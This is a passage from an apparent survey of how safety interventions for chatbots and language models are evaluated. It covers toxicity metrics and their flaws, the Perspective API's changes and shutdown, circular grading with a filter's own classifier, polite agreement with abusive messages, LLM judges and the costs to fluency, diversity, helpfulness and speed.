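| Prompt filter, threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Selective review | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Same prompt thresholds, no review | 6.5% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Prompt filter, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Selective review, retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Reply review blocked seven answers to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. A prompt filter with a better threshold improved safety more at the same refusal rate. After retuning, the selective system was ahead again by about five prompts out of 720. That advantage disappeared when the researchers chose the thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

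The experiment provides little evidence about how well reviewing replies works in harder cases. The harmful prompts mostly sounded harmful, so a prompt filter could catch them. Reviewing the reply should help more when a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer, but these test sets were not designed to test that. Jev also received each reply without the user's message, so it could not have recognised "I agree with you!" as harmful. Finally, an answer to a harmful prompt was not always harmful. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's replies to such prompts, and six were safe.

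### Refusing, deflecting or answering safely

After rejecting a reply, the software still has to send the user another one. If someone asks how to get through a neighbour's locked door, it could refuse, change the subject, or suggest calling the neighbour or a locksmith. Refusals and changes of subject can be fixed texts that the operator checks in advance. A safe answer to the question is usually more useful, but the model has to write it, so it can contain new mistakes and needs another check.

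Even a fixed reply can be wrong in context. Besides the changes of subject, Xu and colleagues tried a reply that apologised for not knowing what to say and thanked the user for sharing, but the thanks could sound like approval after a hateful message. They compared the two kinds of reply only in versions of BlenderBot trained to produce them. Against the original BlenderBot, 40% of judges preferred the version that apologised, a significant loss, and 46% preferred the version that changed the subject, which was not significantly different from an even split. Part of the difference may come from how often the bots used these replies, because in friendly test conversations the apology appeared in 1.2% of replies and the change of subject in 0.2%.

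The best response to an abusive user may depend on the abuse. Xu and colleagues cite experiments by Chin and colleagues in which people enjoyed talking to a bot more when it responded to insults with an emotional apology than when it evaded them or retaliated. Cercas Curry and Rieser studied responses to sexual harassment and found that the response people considered most appropriate varied with the type of remark. Paranjape and colleagues found that users were least likely to offend again when the bot avoided the topic and addressed them by name. These studies measured different things, so they do not establish a single best response.

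They also concern insults, where the user usually loses nothing if the bot changes the subject. For someone with a real question, a refusal is better than a change of subject because it makes clear that the system has declined to answer, so they can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Changing the subject could be dangerous if the user has mentioned suicide, a case that Xu and colleagues did not study.

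A model can also combine a refusal with some help. When a user asked LaMDA whether to buy shares in Ford, it suggested consulting a financial adviser. As the user kept insisting, LaMDA still declined but offered to search for something else. This kind of reply does the least damage after a false alarm, because the user still gets part of an answer. A fixed refusal is better when a jailbreak makes nearly every reply unsafe, since another attempt by the model would probably be unsafe too.

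## Measuring harm in replies

A single test can produce millions of replies, so researchers usually have a classifier or a language model score them. These scores can favour the method under test, and they often don't account for the message that a reply answers.

### Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability

Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations of each opening in *RealToxicityPrompts* and scored them with Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw. They summarised the scores in two ways. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all openings. Toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. If three openings have highest scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is 67%. Unmodified GPT-2 had an expected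 maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic openings and 0.51 on non-toxic openings.

Both measures describe the worst of 25 continuations, while a user normally sees one reply. If each continuation independently has the same probability $p$ of being toxic, the toxicity probability is $1-(1-p)^{25}$.

| Chance that one continuation is toxic | Chance that at least one of 25 is |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 12% |
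| 1% | 22% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 99.6% |

Halving the risk from 20% to 10% barely changes the toxicity probability, while halving it from 1% to 0.5% lowers that probability by ten percentage points.

Openings also differ in risk. Suppose one model always writes toxic text after half of the openings and never after the rest, while another has a 2.7% chance of doing so every time. Both have a toxicity probability of 50%, but the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that score as toxic, is 50% for the first model and 2.7% for the second. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that toxic fraction is the main toxicity measure in HELM, a public benchmark of language models.

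Comparisons are fair only if every method generates the same number of continuations. When GPT-2 wrote without an opening, its expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.44 over 25 continuations to 0.65 over 100. Gehman and colleagues found that PPLM had a toxicity probability of 49% on toxic openings, the lowest of any method they tried, but they drew only 10 continuations per opening because PPLM was slow. With 25, the probability could have been as high as 81%, against 88% for unmodified GPT-2.

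The continuations were also very short. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can give too little context to judge toxicity. A fixed token limit can cut a word in half and leave "ass" at the end, which a classifier may flag. Automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings on longer texts.

### What a Perspective score means

Perspective's score is meant as the probability that a text is toxic, not as a measure of how toxic it is. As Welbl and colleagues explain, a text that scores 0.7 is therefore not necessarily more toxic than one that scores 0.5. For example, a mild but obvious insult can score higher than a veiled threat.

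Researchers disagree about whether the scores are accurate probabilities. Gehman and colleagues treat them as calibrated, meaning that about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 would be toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. They could both be right if the scores are calibrated only for text with that mixture. In that case, if 5% of a model's replies are toxic, the odds of toxicity are 19 times lower than in the balanced dataset. By Bayes' rule, a reply scoring 0.7 would then have an 11% chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.9 a 32% chance.

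Perspective also seems less accurate on text written by models. Three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers labelled samples by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 GPT-2 continuations.

### Grading a filter with its own classifier

A filter that removes every reply its classifier flags will look perfect if the same classifier is used to evaluate the remaining replies. The classifier in the earlier example catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. If 20% of the model's replies are unsafe, the filter lets through 20 unsafe and 760 safe replies out of 1,000, and the classifier would rate all 780 as safe.

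| Who grades the replies | Unsafe before filtering | Unsafe after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 20% | 2.6% |
| The filter's own classifier | 22% | 0% |
| An equally accurate classifier with unrelated mistakes | 22% | 7.2% |

The independent classifier overstates the remaining harm because it wrongly flags 38 of the 760 safe replies. If its mistakes partly overlapped with the filter's, the reported figure would fall between 0% and 7.2%. The figure therefore depends on both how safe the replies are and how similar the two classifiers are.

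Xu and colleagues gave this reason for using only human judgement to assess the safety of BlenderBot with a filter, though they still used automatic classifiers to compare models without one. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) notes that a safety classifier was already running when Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a later version of the chatbot, to the public, so every unsafe reply in the resulting data is one that the classifier had missed.

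The overlap can also come from training data. In the test of value-filtered decoding, one language model both labelled the training data and judged the results. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective to remove toxic documents from their training data because it matched their evaluation tool. Their filter on finished replies used a different classifier, so its results are less circular.

### What human raters found at DeepMind

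Welbl and colleagues checked their scores against human ratings of 300 continuations per version of the model. They oversampled high-scoring texts, then weighted the ratings to correct for this. At least three of the 49 raters judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The researchers counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, left out the few "not sure" answers, and took the average.

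Raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the unmodified model. This measure is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Welbl and colleagues call this level of agreement fair and similar to that in earlier studies.

Versions of the model with lower Perspective scores mostly had lower toxicity ratings from humans too, so the interventions did make the text less toxic. However, the two measures agreed poorly on texts that still scored high after strong detoxification. Most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives, and the problem grew as the researchers strengthened or combined interventions. Many of these texts mentioned a social group. When the researchers trained a model on only the least toxic documents, 30.2% of its continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

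As with guard models, false alarms make up a larger share of a classifier's flags when harm is rarer. With the error rates in the example above, 18% of flags are wrong if 200 of 1,000 replies are toxic, and 85% if only 10 are. When toxic replies are that rare, lowering the score further would mostly remove harmless text and would affect what a model can write about minority groups. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would judge the text less toxic if the score improved further.

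### A measuring tool that changed and is closing

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without letting users keep the old version. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same *RealToxicityPrompts* texts in February 2023, the number of openings rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives 49%.

The new scores also changed how models compared with each other. HELM was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its stored continuations, but 13 of its 37 models received a different toxic fraction and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd.

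Comparisons between interventions have the same problem. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its original paper and 23.6% after rescoring only months later. The UDDIA paper had copied the results of competing methods from the 2021 DExperts paper without rescoring their texts. If the classifier becomes more lenient between the two scorings, a new method can get a better score than an old one without producing safer text.

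Rescoring the continuations but not the openings can introduce another error by making models look safer on "toxic" openings than they would under one consistent standard. Many openings that counted as toxic in 2020 no longer would, and these milder openings lead to less toxic text.

Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models. After the closure, nobody will be able to recheck those results or score a new model's replies on the same scale. Hartmann's team has published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so others can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts.

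They do not think that any available replacement solves the problem:

- Detoxify, an open classifier, learned from Jigsaw's public datasets, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free but has fixed categories, and the company can change the model behind its "latest" label.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight guard models that read a written policy. This makes the definition of harm explicit, but each research team can write a different policy, and teams seldom track versions of their prompts.

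These objections come from the tools' documentation, since Hartmann and colleagues did not test how often each tool is wrong. They advise using human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with fixed versions. Researchers who use a language model as a judge should publish its settings and full instructions.

A replacement for Perspective would also need testing in every language it covers. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues report that Perspective wrongly scores German text as more toxic, so a chatbot could have received a worse score just because it replied in German.

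### Polite agreement with abuse

A classifier given only the reply cannot detect the harm in a polite "I agree with you!" to an abusive message. Baheti, Sap and colleagues studied this kind of harm in 2,000 Reddit threads in *Just Say No* (2021). They had DialoGPT and GPT-3 reply to each thread, then asked five crowdworkers to label which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with earlier ones.

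Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of safe ones. The researchers suggest that users who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it. Both models, trained on similar text, were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

Whether a reply expresses agreement is hard to label. Pairs of crowdworkers chose the same label 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.22. Most replies are neutral, so raters who guessed at random in the same proportions would match about 81% of the time. The best automatic classifier was also weak, with an average F1 score of 0.53 over the three labels.

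Baheti and colleagues tried two ways to make DialoGPT agree less with offensive comments. The first was further training on safe, neutral replies. The second was training with control tokens, which are labels such as "safe" placed before a reply during generation to request that kind of text. Both change the model's weights, so neither is a decoding-time method. Two annotators judged the models' replies to 250 offensive threads, and a third person settled disagreements.

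| Model | Agrees | Disagrees | Offensive | Plausible reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 7.2% | 26.0% | 65.2% |
| Further training on safe, neutral replies | 17.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% | 77.2% |
| Control tokens | 21.6% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| BlenderBot | 26.0% | 14.4% | 13.6% | 91.2% |

BlenderBot was the least offensive model and the one that agreed most, often with openings such as "I know right?" *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) also found it the safest of three chatbots but too eager to agree, sometimes in unsafe contexts. BlenderBot may agree more than DialoGPT partly because its replies are more coherent, since a reply that makes no sense is unlikely to express agreement.

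In the human ratings, further training reduced agreement from 53 replies to 43, a 19% drop that could be chance. The stance classifier, run on a larger set of 500 threads, showed a 35% drop. For control tokens, the classifier showed a 17% drop and the human ratings showed none. The same classifier had chosen the neutral replies used for training, so the gap is probably another case of a method learning its evaluator's mistakes.

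### Steering the stance of a reply

Qian and Yan (2022), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, left DialoGPT's weights unchanged and trained prefixes, which are short blocks of numbers that the model processes as if they were earlier text. The difficulty is that the right stance depends on the user. A chatbot may agree that the weather is nice but should not agree with a slur. Their method works in two steps:

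1. The software puts a trained "meta prefix" in front of the user's message, and the model's output is a new prefix suited to that message.
2. The software adds this new prefix to another one that discourages toxic language, and the sum guides the reply.

Training penalizes the system when offensive and harmless messages lead to prefixes that are too similar. This pushes the system to tell the two kinds of message apart without a separate classifier.

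Qian and Yan's method lowered the average score for supporting the user on offensive messages from 0.253 to 0.225, while three simpler prefix methods raised it to between 0.315 and 0.324. Their method also changed the stance of replies to harmless messages much less than the simpler methods did. It did not reduce the toxicity of the replies, and perplexity rose from 110 to 157. Without the training penalties, support for offensive messages fell further, to 0.200, but the model also contradicted harmless messages more often.

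The evidence for this modest gain is weak because it comes only from an automatic stance classifier, with no human ratings. According to that classifier, unmodified DialoGPT supported offensive messages slightly less than harmless ones (0.253 against 0.262). But in human labels on the same collection of threads, DialoGPT agreed with offensive comments almost twice as often as with harmless ones, so the classifier may not measure the behaviour the method was designed to change.

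*GrounDial* (Kim, Dai and colleagues, 2024) steers BlenderBot with written social rules, without further training. For each message, it finds the three most similar rules in a list of 6,868, such as "It is bad to drive after drinking too much." It puts these rules before the message and, at each decoding step, shifts the next-token probabilities towards the words in the rules. When a user planned to drive home after three bottles of wine, BlenderBot without GrounDial replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun." With GrounDial, it replied that the user should be more careful because driving drunk is not safe.

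The table shows the average share of replies that three safety classifiers labelled safe after reading both the user's message and the reply. The last column shows the share that another classifier judged to agree with the rule people had written for that conversation.

| BlenderBot with | Safe | Agrees with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 67.0% | 32.0% |
| Rules in the prompt only | 67.3% | 46.5% |
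| Shifted probabilities only | 83.6% | 38.6% |
| GrounDial (both) | 77.4% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning on safe dialogues | 87.2% | 39.2% |

Shifting the probabilities alone made replies safer than the full method did, although Kim and colleagues present the method's two parts as complementary. Putting rules in the prompt had almost no effect on safety. For example, when a user planned to give a baby a rattlesnake to play with, the model with rules in its prompt replied, "That sounds like a good idea. I hope it doesn't bite your baby."

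The agreement figures may be too high. The list of rules came from the test set, so it included the correct rule for every conversation. GrounDial also makes the rule's own words more likely to appear in the reply, and a classifier may mistake those words for agreement with the rule. The shifted probabilities also produced misspellings such as "tortue" for "torture".

All of these experiments used older models that agreed readily, so their results are little guide to how often current chat models agree. They do show that a low toxicity score for a reply is no evidence that the model avoided endorsing abuse.

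### Guard models and language-model judges

Tests on current models more often use questions from BeaverTails or HH-RLHF. BeaverTails contains questions and answers that people labelled for 14 kinds of harm. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains pairs of replies in which people marked the better one. Those labels apply only to the replies in the datasets, so researchers judge the new replies that an intervention produces with either a guard model or a general language model given written instructions for judging them.

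Such judges can detect dangerous advice that contains no rude words, and they can assess the user's message as well as the reply. But their standards differ. In the later test of CARE, one judge's estimate of the remaining harm was more than three times the other's. Both showed a large improvement, so the choice of judge affected the measured amount of remaining harm much more than the conclusion that the method worked.

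A judge's overall accuracy reveals little about such figures. If 10% of replies are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe is right 90% of the time. Researchers need two separate numbers, the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, $s$, and the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, $f$. If it flags a share $m$ of all replies, the true share of harmful ones is

$$h = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

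In the filter example, the independent classifier had $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$. It flagged 7.2% of the filtered replies, and the formula recovers the true figure of 2.6%. The correction works only if the judge's error rates on the replies being tested match the $s$ and $f$ used in the formula. When the filter's own classifier graded the replies, it flagged none, and the formula would give −5.9%, which is impossible. An intervention can change the judge's error rates by removing the harmful replies that the judge can detect. Researchers therefore have to measure those rates on replies produced with the intervention, not only on the base model's.

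Some answers to harmful prompts are safe, as in the test of Jev. Counting every answer as a failure would overstate the harm, and a method could improve its score by replacing even safe answers with refusals.

### When people disagree

Human labels avoid some of these problems, but the result depends on how researchers combine the votes. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of finding a reply offensive. If five people vote, a majority will call it offensive 16% of the time. Baheti and colleagues counted a comment in their dataset as offensive if at least two of five people did, which would raise the figure to 47%.

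Some disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) estimated how sensitive individual users were to six kinds of toxicity, including insults, threats and profanity. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated replies from 0 to 100. For each kind of toxicity, they averaged the Perspective scores of the replies a person had rated, giving more weight to replies the person disliked. The resulting profiles varied widely between users.

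However, this calculation mixes what people dislike with which replies they saw. Someone who rated every reply 50 would get a profile equal to the average toxicity of those replies, and would seem more sensitive after seeing ruder ones. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the profiles as a proxy.

They then tested seven methods for adapting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each user without retraining it. The methods included rewriting the prompt, penalising tokens with a toxicity classifier, combining expert and anti-expert predictions, and choosing among finished replies. They measured how far a reply's six Perspective scores were from those of the reply the user had liked best. All seven methods reduced this distance, by 28% to 47%. Adding safety instructions and examples to the prompt reduced it most, but mostly by making replies milder for everyone. Penalising tokens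 and choosing among finished replies changed the scores less overall but matched individual profiles better.

An average can also hide a method's harm to one group. Prompt rewriting moved replies further from the preferences of mixed-race users, although the groups differed in size and some of the variation may be due to chance.

Diaconescu and colleagues used Detoxify to choose tokens or replies and kept Perspective as a separate evaluator. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so the two tools probably share some mistakes. The user profiles that guided the methods also came from Perspective. Asking the same users to rate the new replies would better test whether the adaptation worked.

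### What an evaluation should report

A reader needs at least the following to judge a claim that a method reduces harm:

- **The test itself.** This means the prompts, the number and length of replies per prompt, and the decoding settings, which should be the same with and without the intervention. Some of the test conversations should contain abusive messages that a model could politely endorse.
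- **The share of individual replies that are harmful, with a margin of error.** Finding no harmful reply in 200 independent trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%. Twenty-five replies to one prompt are weaker evidence than single replies to 25 prompts, because they tend to succeed or fail together.
- **The judge's exact version, instructions and threshold, and the date of scoring.** The judge should read the whole conversation and should have had no part in training or guiding the method. It should also score the base model's replies again instead of relying on published figures.
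- **A human check of replies both with and without the intervention.** Raters should not know which is which, and the sample must include replies that the judge passed, or its misses will stay hidden. The report should give both of the judge's error rates, the level of agreement between raters and the rule for combining their votes.
- **The replies, unless publishing them would be dangerous.** Pozzobon and colleagues could correct old comparisons only because other researchers had released their models' texts, and those texts will still be available for new judges to score after Perspective closes.

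## Measuring the cost in fluency, diversity, helpfulness and speed

A chatbot could avoid insulting anyone by sending only empty replies, so a test of harm also needs a test of what the method makes worse. For GPT-2, researchers mostly used two automatic scores, perplexity for fluency and distinct-n for diversity. For chat models, they more often ask a judge whether a reply is helpful and compare it with the base model's reply.

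### Perplexity and distinct-n

To measure perplexity, researchers have a second language model, usually a larger one, read a finished text and record the probability it gives each token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 5 means that the scoring model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. Distinct-n counts word sequences instead:

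$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

The table gives both scores for two possible replies to "I got the answer wrong again" and for a string of random words. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Text | Probability of each word | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
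| Everyone gets some of them wrong | 0.05, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| I know I know I know | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Purple argue seven beneath cheese slowly | 0.00001 each | 100,000 | 1.0 |

A repetitive reply such as "I know I know I know" can have a lower perplexity than a sensible one because each repetition makes the next easier to predict. Distinct-2, the proportion of word pairs that are distinct, detects the repetition but gives random words a perfect score if no pair repeats. Neither metric measures whether a reply is true or useful.

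Perplexity also depends on the scoring model. Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same unmodified continuations twice, first with a larger model from the same family as the one that generated them and then with Qwen3-14B. The perplexity of Llama 3.1-8B rose from 3.54 to 4.46, while that of Qwen3-4B fell from 4.28 to 4.09, so changing the scorer reversed their order. They prefer the same-family scorer and conclude that Llama is more fluent. But the two same-family scorers are different models with different vocabularies, so 3.54 and 4.28 are not on the same scale. Perplexity is more reliable for comparing an intervention with its own base model under a single scorer.

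A few garbled texts can also greatly raise an average. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues had GPT-2 write sentences containing given keywords, the average perplexity in one test was 36, but the worst sentence had a perplexity of 1,570. One such sentence among 100 would raise the average by about 15.

### Seven rows from different studies

The table shows seven rows from the results that Yidou-Weng and colleagues collected for GPT-2 Large on non-toxic openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The third column, added here, gives the unmodified model's toxicity in the study each row came from.

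| Method | Openings with a toxic continuation | Unmodified GPT-2 in the original study | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | – | 25.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 52.0% | 32.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 52.0% | 60.03 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| FUDGE | 37.1% | 52.0% | 12.97 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 52.0% | 32.41 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| TRACE | 1.6% | 25.4% | 29.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
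| LTLA | 1.5% | 25.4% | 29.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the original studies, PPLM left GPT-2's toxicity about the same and FUDGE lowered it. Without the third column, PPLM would seem to double it and FUDGE to raise it by nearly half. *TRACE Back from the Future*, which published most of these rows first, took the older ones from papers of 2021 and 2022. The unmodified model's toxicity fell from 52.0% in the older results to 25.4% in the newer ones, but its perplexity hardly changed (25.45 and 25.57). The text was probably much the same, so the most likely explanation is that the toxicity classifier had changed. Pozzobon and colleagues warn against borrowing results in this way.

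Comparing each method with its own baseline gives a rough correction. By this measure, DExperts removes about 75% of the toxicity and TRACE about 94%. TRACE still does better, but by less than the raw rates (12.8% for DExperts and 1.6% for TRACE) suggest. Determining the size of the gap would require rescoring the old texts.

The collected table also appears to contain a copying error. It lists FUDGE's average maximum toxicity as 0.302, but the source table in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022) lists 0.437 for FUDGE and 0.302 for DExperts. The error makes FUDGE look better than DExperts on one toxicity measure and nearly three times as bad on the other.

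The perplexities are easier to compare, because the studies used the same fixed scorer, GPT-2 XL. GeDi's perplexity of 60.03 is more than twice the base model's, so its continuations were much less predictable. They were only slightly less grammatical, however. In *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, an automatic grammar checker accepted 85.5% of GeDi's continuations and 88.3% of the base model's. Unusual word choices or a few very bad texts could have raised the perplexity without much effect on the grammar results.

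FUDGE's perplexity of 12.97 is half the base model's, but its continuations had the lowest distinct-2 in the table. Its distinct-1, which counts single words, was 0.47 against 0.58 for the base model. Both low scores are signs of repetition and heavy use of common words, so the lower perplexity doesn't show that FUDGE improved GPT-2's writing. For this reason, the 2022 paper ranks methods by how close their perplexity is to the base model's rather than by how low it is. On that ranking, LTLA and TRACE come first among the methods in the table, DExperts and PPLM follow, and FUDGE is far behind.

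The distinct-3 column is less informative than it looks, because these studies divide the number of distinct three-word sequences by the length of the text, not by the total number of sequences. A 15-word continuation contains only 13 three-word sequences, so its distinct-3 can't exceed 0.87, and most values in the column are already near that limit. Length also affects perplexity. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues had GPT-2 write 1,000 tokens, the unmodified model's perplexity was 13.74 and its distinct-3 was 0.948. LTLA hardly changed either figure (13.65 and 0.943) and lowered the share of openings that led to toxic text from 22.6% to 0.6%.

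### Variety across repeated replies

Diversity can mean variety within a reply or between replies. If a chatbot tells the same ten-word joke to ten users, each reply may have a distinct-2 of 1.0, but the ten together have a distinct-2 of 0.1. The GPT-2 studies count sequences across 25 continuations of the same opening, so they measure some of the variety between replies.

*TRACE Back from the Future* also reports entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible continuations. Entropy was 52.1 for unmodified GPT-2 Large, 52.5 with TRACE, and 39.5 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of safety training. Because entropy is logarithmic, the drop after DPO means the effective number of different continuations fell by a factor of at least several thousand. Distinct-2 makes this loss of diversity look small, since it fell only from 0.87 to 0.76.

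Ratings from a language-model judge can understate a loss of diversity. On Gemma-2B, DPO lowered distinct-2 from 0.86 to 0.74, but the judge's diversity rating fell only from 2.93 to 2.86, and its fluency rating rose.

Neither of those models was a chat model. In a 2026 test that comes closer, Yidou-Weng and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that follows instructions about images, write 25 captions for each picture in a set of hateful memes. Distinct-2 was 0.45 with no intervention and 0.48 with LTLA, so steering did not narrow the range of captions. Perplexity rose by half, from 2.36 to 3.56, while average maximum toxicity fell from 0.249 to 0.188. The low distinct-2 scores do not prove that chat training reduced variety, because captions of the same picture naturally share many words.

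A more direct test of a chatbot's diversity would sample many replies to harmless open questions, such as requests for a story or a name for a cat, and compare the replies with and without the intervention. The test should exclude dangerous requests, because giving every user the same refusal lowers diversity but does no damage.

### Judging the replies of chat models

Human raters can assess qualities that perplexity misses, such as coherence, which their ratings showed SalienSimTop-k damaged less than PPLM did. Raters can also miss changes that automatic scores detect. Welbl and colleagues asked people whether continuations were comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt, and no intervention changed the average ratings by more than four percentage points. PPLM's good ratings may overstate its quality, because the researchers had to remove degenerate samples from its output.

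Researchers often use a language model to judge helpfulness, and the result depends on its instructions. Einbinder and colleagues told theirs to call a reply helpful if it did what the user asked, even if the request was for help with a crime, and to call refusals and safe alternatives unhelpful. When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model gave advice on planning a theft. With value-filtered decoding, it gave tips on appraising and collecting jewellery, a safer reply that counts as unhelpful under those instructions.

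This definition usefully keeps helpfulness separate from safety, but it also means an intervention that works on harmful requests must lower the helpfulness score. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF.

| Target rate of needless interventions | Rated harmless | Rated helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.830 | 0.500 | 68.9 |
| 25% | 0.895 | 0.475 | 65.4 |
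| 45% | 0.935 | 0.450 | 61.7 |
| 65% | 0.960 | 0.430 | 57.4 |
| 85% | 0.960 | 0.420 | 44.7 |

Helpfulness falls by 8 points from the first row to the last, while harmlessness rises by 13. The whole loss in helpfulness could come from harmful answers that became refusals. Some of it could also be chance, since each helpfulness figure has a standard error of 3.5 points.

Another approach measures how similar the new reply is to the base model's. Einbinder and colleagues converted both replies into embeddings and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The earlier finding that value-filtered decoding stays close to the base model is based on this measure. However, it mostly captures subject matter, so changing one digit in the dose of a medicine would barely affect it.

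Similarity scores also need a baseline, because a chat model that samples its replies rarely writes the same one twice. If two unmodified replies to the same question have a similarity of 0.8, an intervention that also scores 0.8 may not have changed anything that matters. Value-filtered decoding has an advantage in this comparison because it keeps each token the base model sampled unless the filter rejects it. Einbinder and colleagues found no unchanged replies for the other methods, but resampling alone would change most replies.

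### How averages hide damage to safe replies

Suppose 900 of 1,000 base replies are safe and 100 are harmful, and a judge scores quality from 0 to 100. An intervention turns the harmful replies into sensible refusals, which raises their scores by 40 points each. It also makes the safe replies clumsier, which lowers their scores by 4 points each. The average score rises by (100 × 40 − 900 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.4 points, even though nine in ten replies got worse.

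Researchers can avoid this by reporting results separately for safe and unsafe base replies. Einbinder and colleagues did so on HH-RLHF. ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS lowered similarity, helpfulness and even safety when the base reply was safe, while value-filtered decoding had no significant effect. When the base reply was unsafe, the methods performed about equally well.

Part of that difference may come from how the groups were formed. If a prompt leads to a safe reply 90% of the time, a second unmodified reply will be unsafe 10% of the time even when the first was safe. A method that redraws every reply therefore seems to make the safe group less safe even if it does no harm on average. Sampling a second unmodified reply to each prompt as a control would show how much of the drop in safety comes from the steering.

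Value-filtered decoding has a proven bound on the rate of needless intervention. This rate counts every changed safe reply, even if the new version is just as good, and it doesn't measure whether changes to unsafe replies were useful. For example, the filter's 5% setting on HH-RLHF changed about 17 of every 100 replies without improving safety. About 84 of the 100 were safe to begin with, so only about four changes were needless and about 13 fell on the 16 unsafe replies. Most of those 13 changes probably replaced one harmful reply with another.

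### Speed, waiting and computation

In 2020, PPLM took 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone. More recent methods are much faster. The table gives the decoding times that Yidou-Weng and colleagues report, relative to unmodified GPT-2.

| Method | Extra work | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| LTLA | A small calculation for each token | 1.14 |
| GeDi and DExperts | Two further model runs for each token | 2–3 |
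| MuCoLa | Up to 250 rounds of revision of the whole text | 15–20 |
| PPLM | Several gradient steps for each token | 40 |

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* introduced MuCoLa, which starts from random tokens and repeatedly adjusts all of them together until the text is probable and passes a toxicity classifier.

These ratios depend on the implementation and the hardware. PPLM took 40 times as long as GPT-2 in this table, 70 times as long in the 2020 figures, and about 270 times as long in the DExperts experiments. The 14% figure for LTLA excludes preparation, which included generating 10 million texts from the base model and training the hidden Markov model on them.

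Speed also depends on the strength of the intervention. Value-filtered decoding was 35% slower at its strictest setting than at its mildest, because it rejected more tokens. Reducing the number of candidates from 40 to 10 raised the speed at the strictest setting from 44.7 to 48.8 tokens per second, with no clear effect on harmlessness or helpfulness.

An average time per prompt may not show that some prompts take much longer. Saglam and Kalogerias report that TIDE took an average of 9 seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1-8B, but a median of only 3.3 seconds. A few difficult prompts took far longer than the rest and raised the average.

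TIDE's running time understates how much computation it uses. It generates 17 continuations per round in parallel, so a round takes about as long as generating one. But with an average of 3.15 rounds, the server generates about 54 continuations per answer and needs a toxicity score for each. Scoring them required asking the Perspective team for a larger quota.

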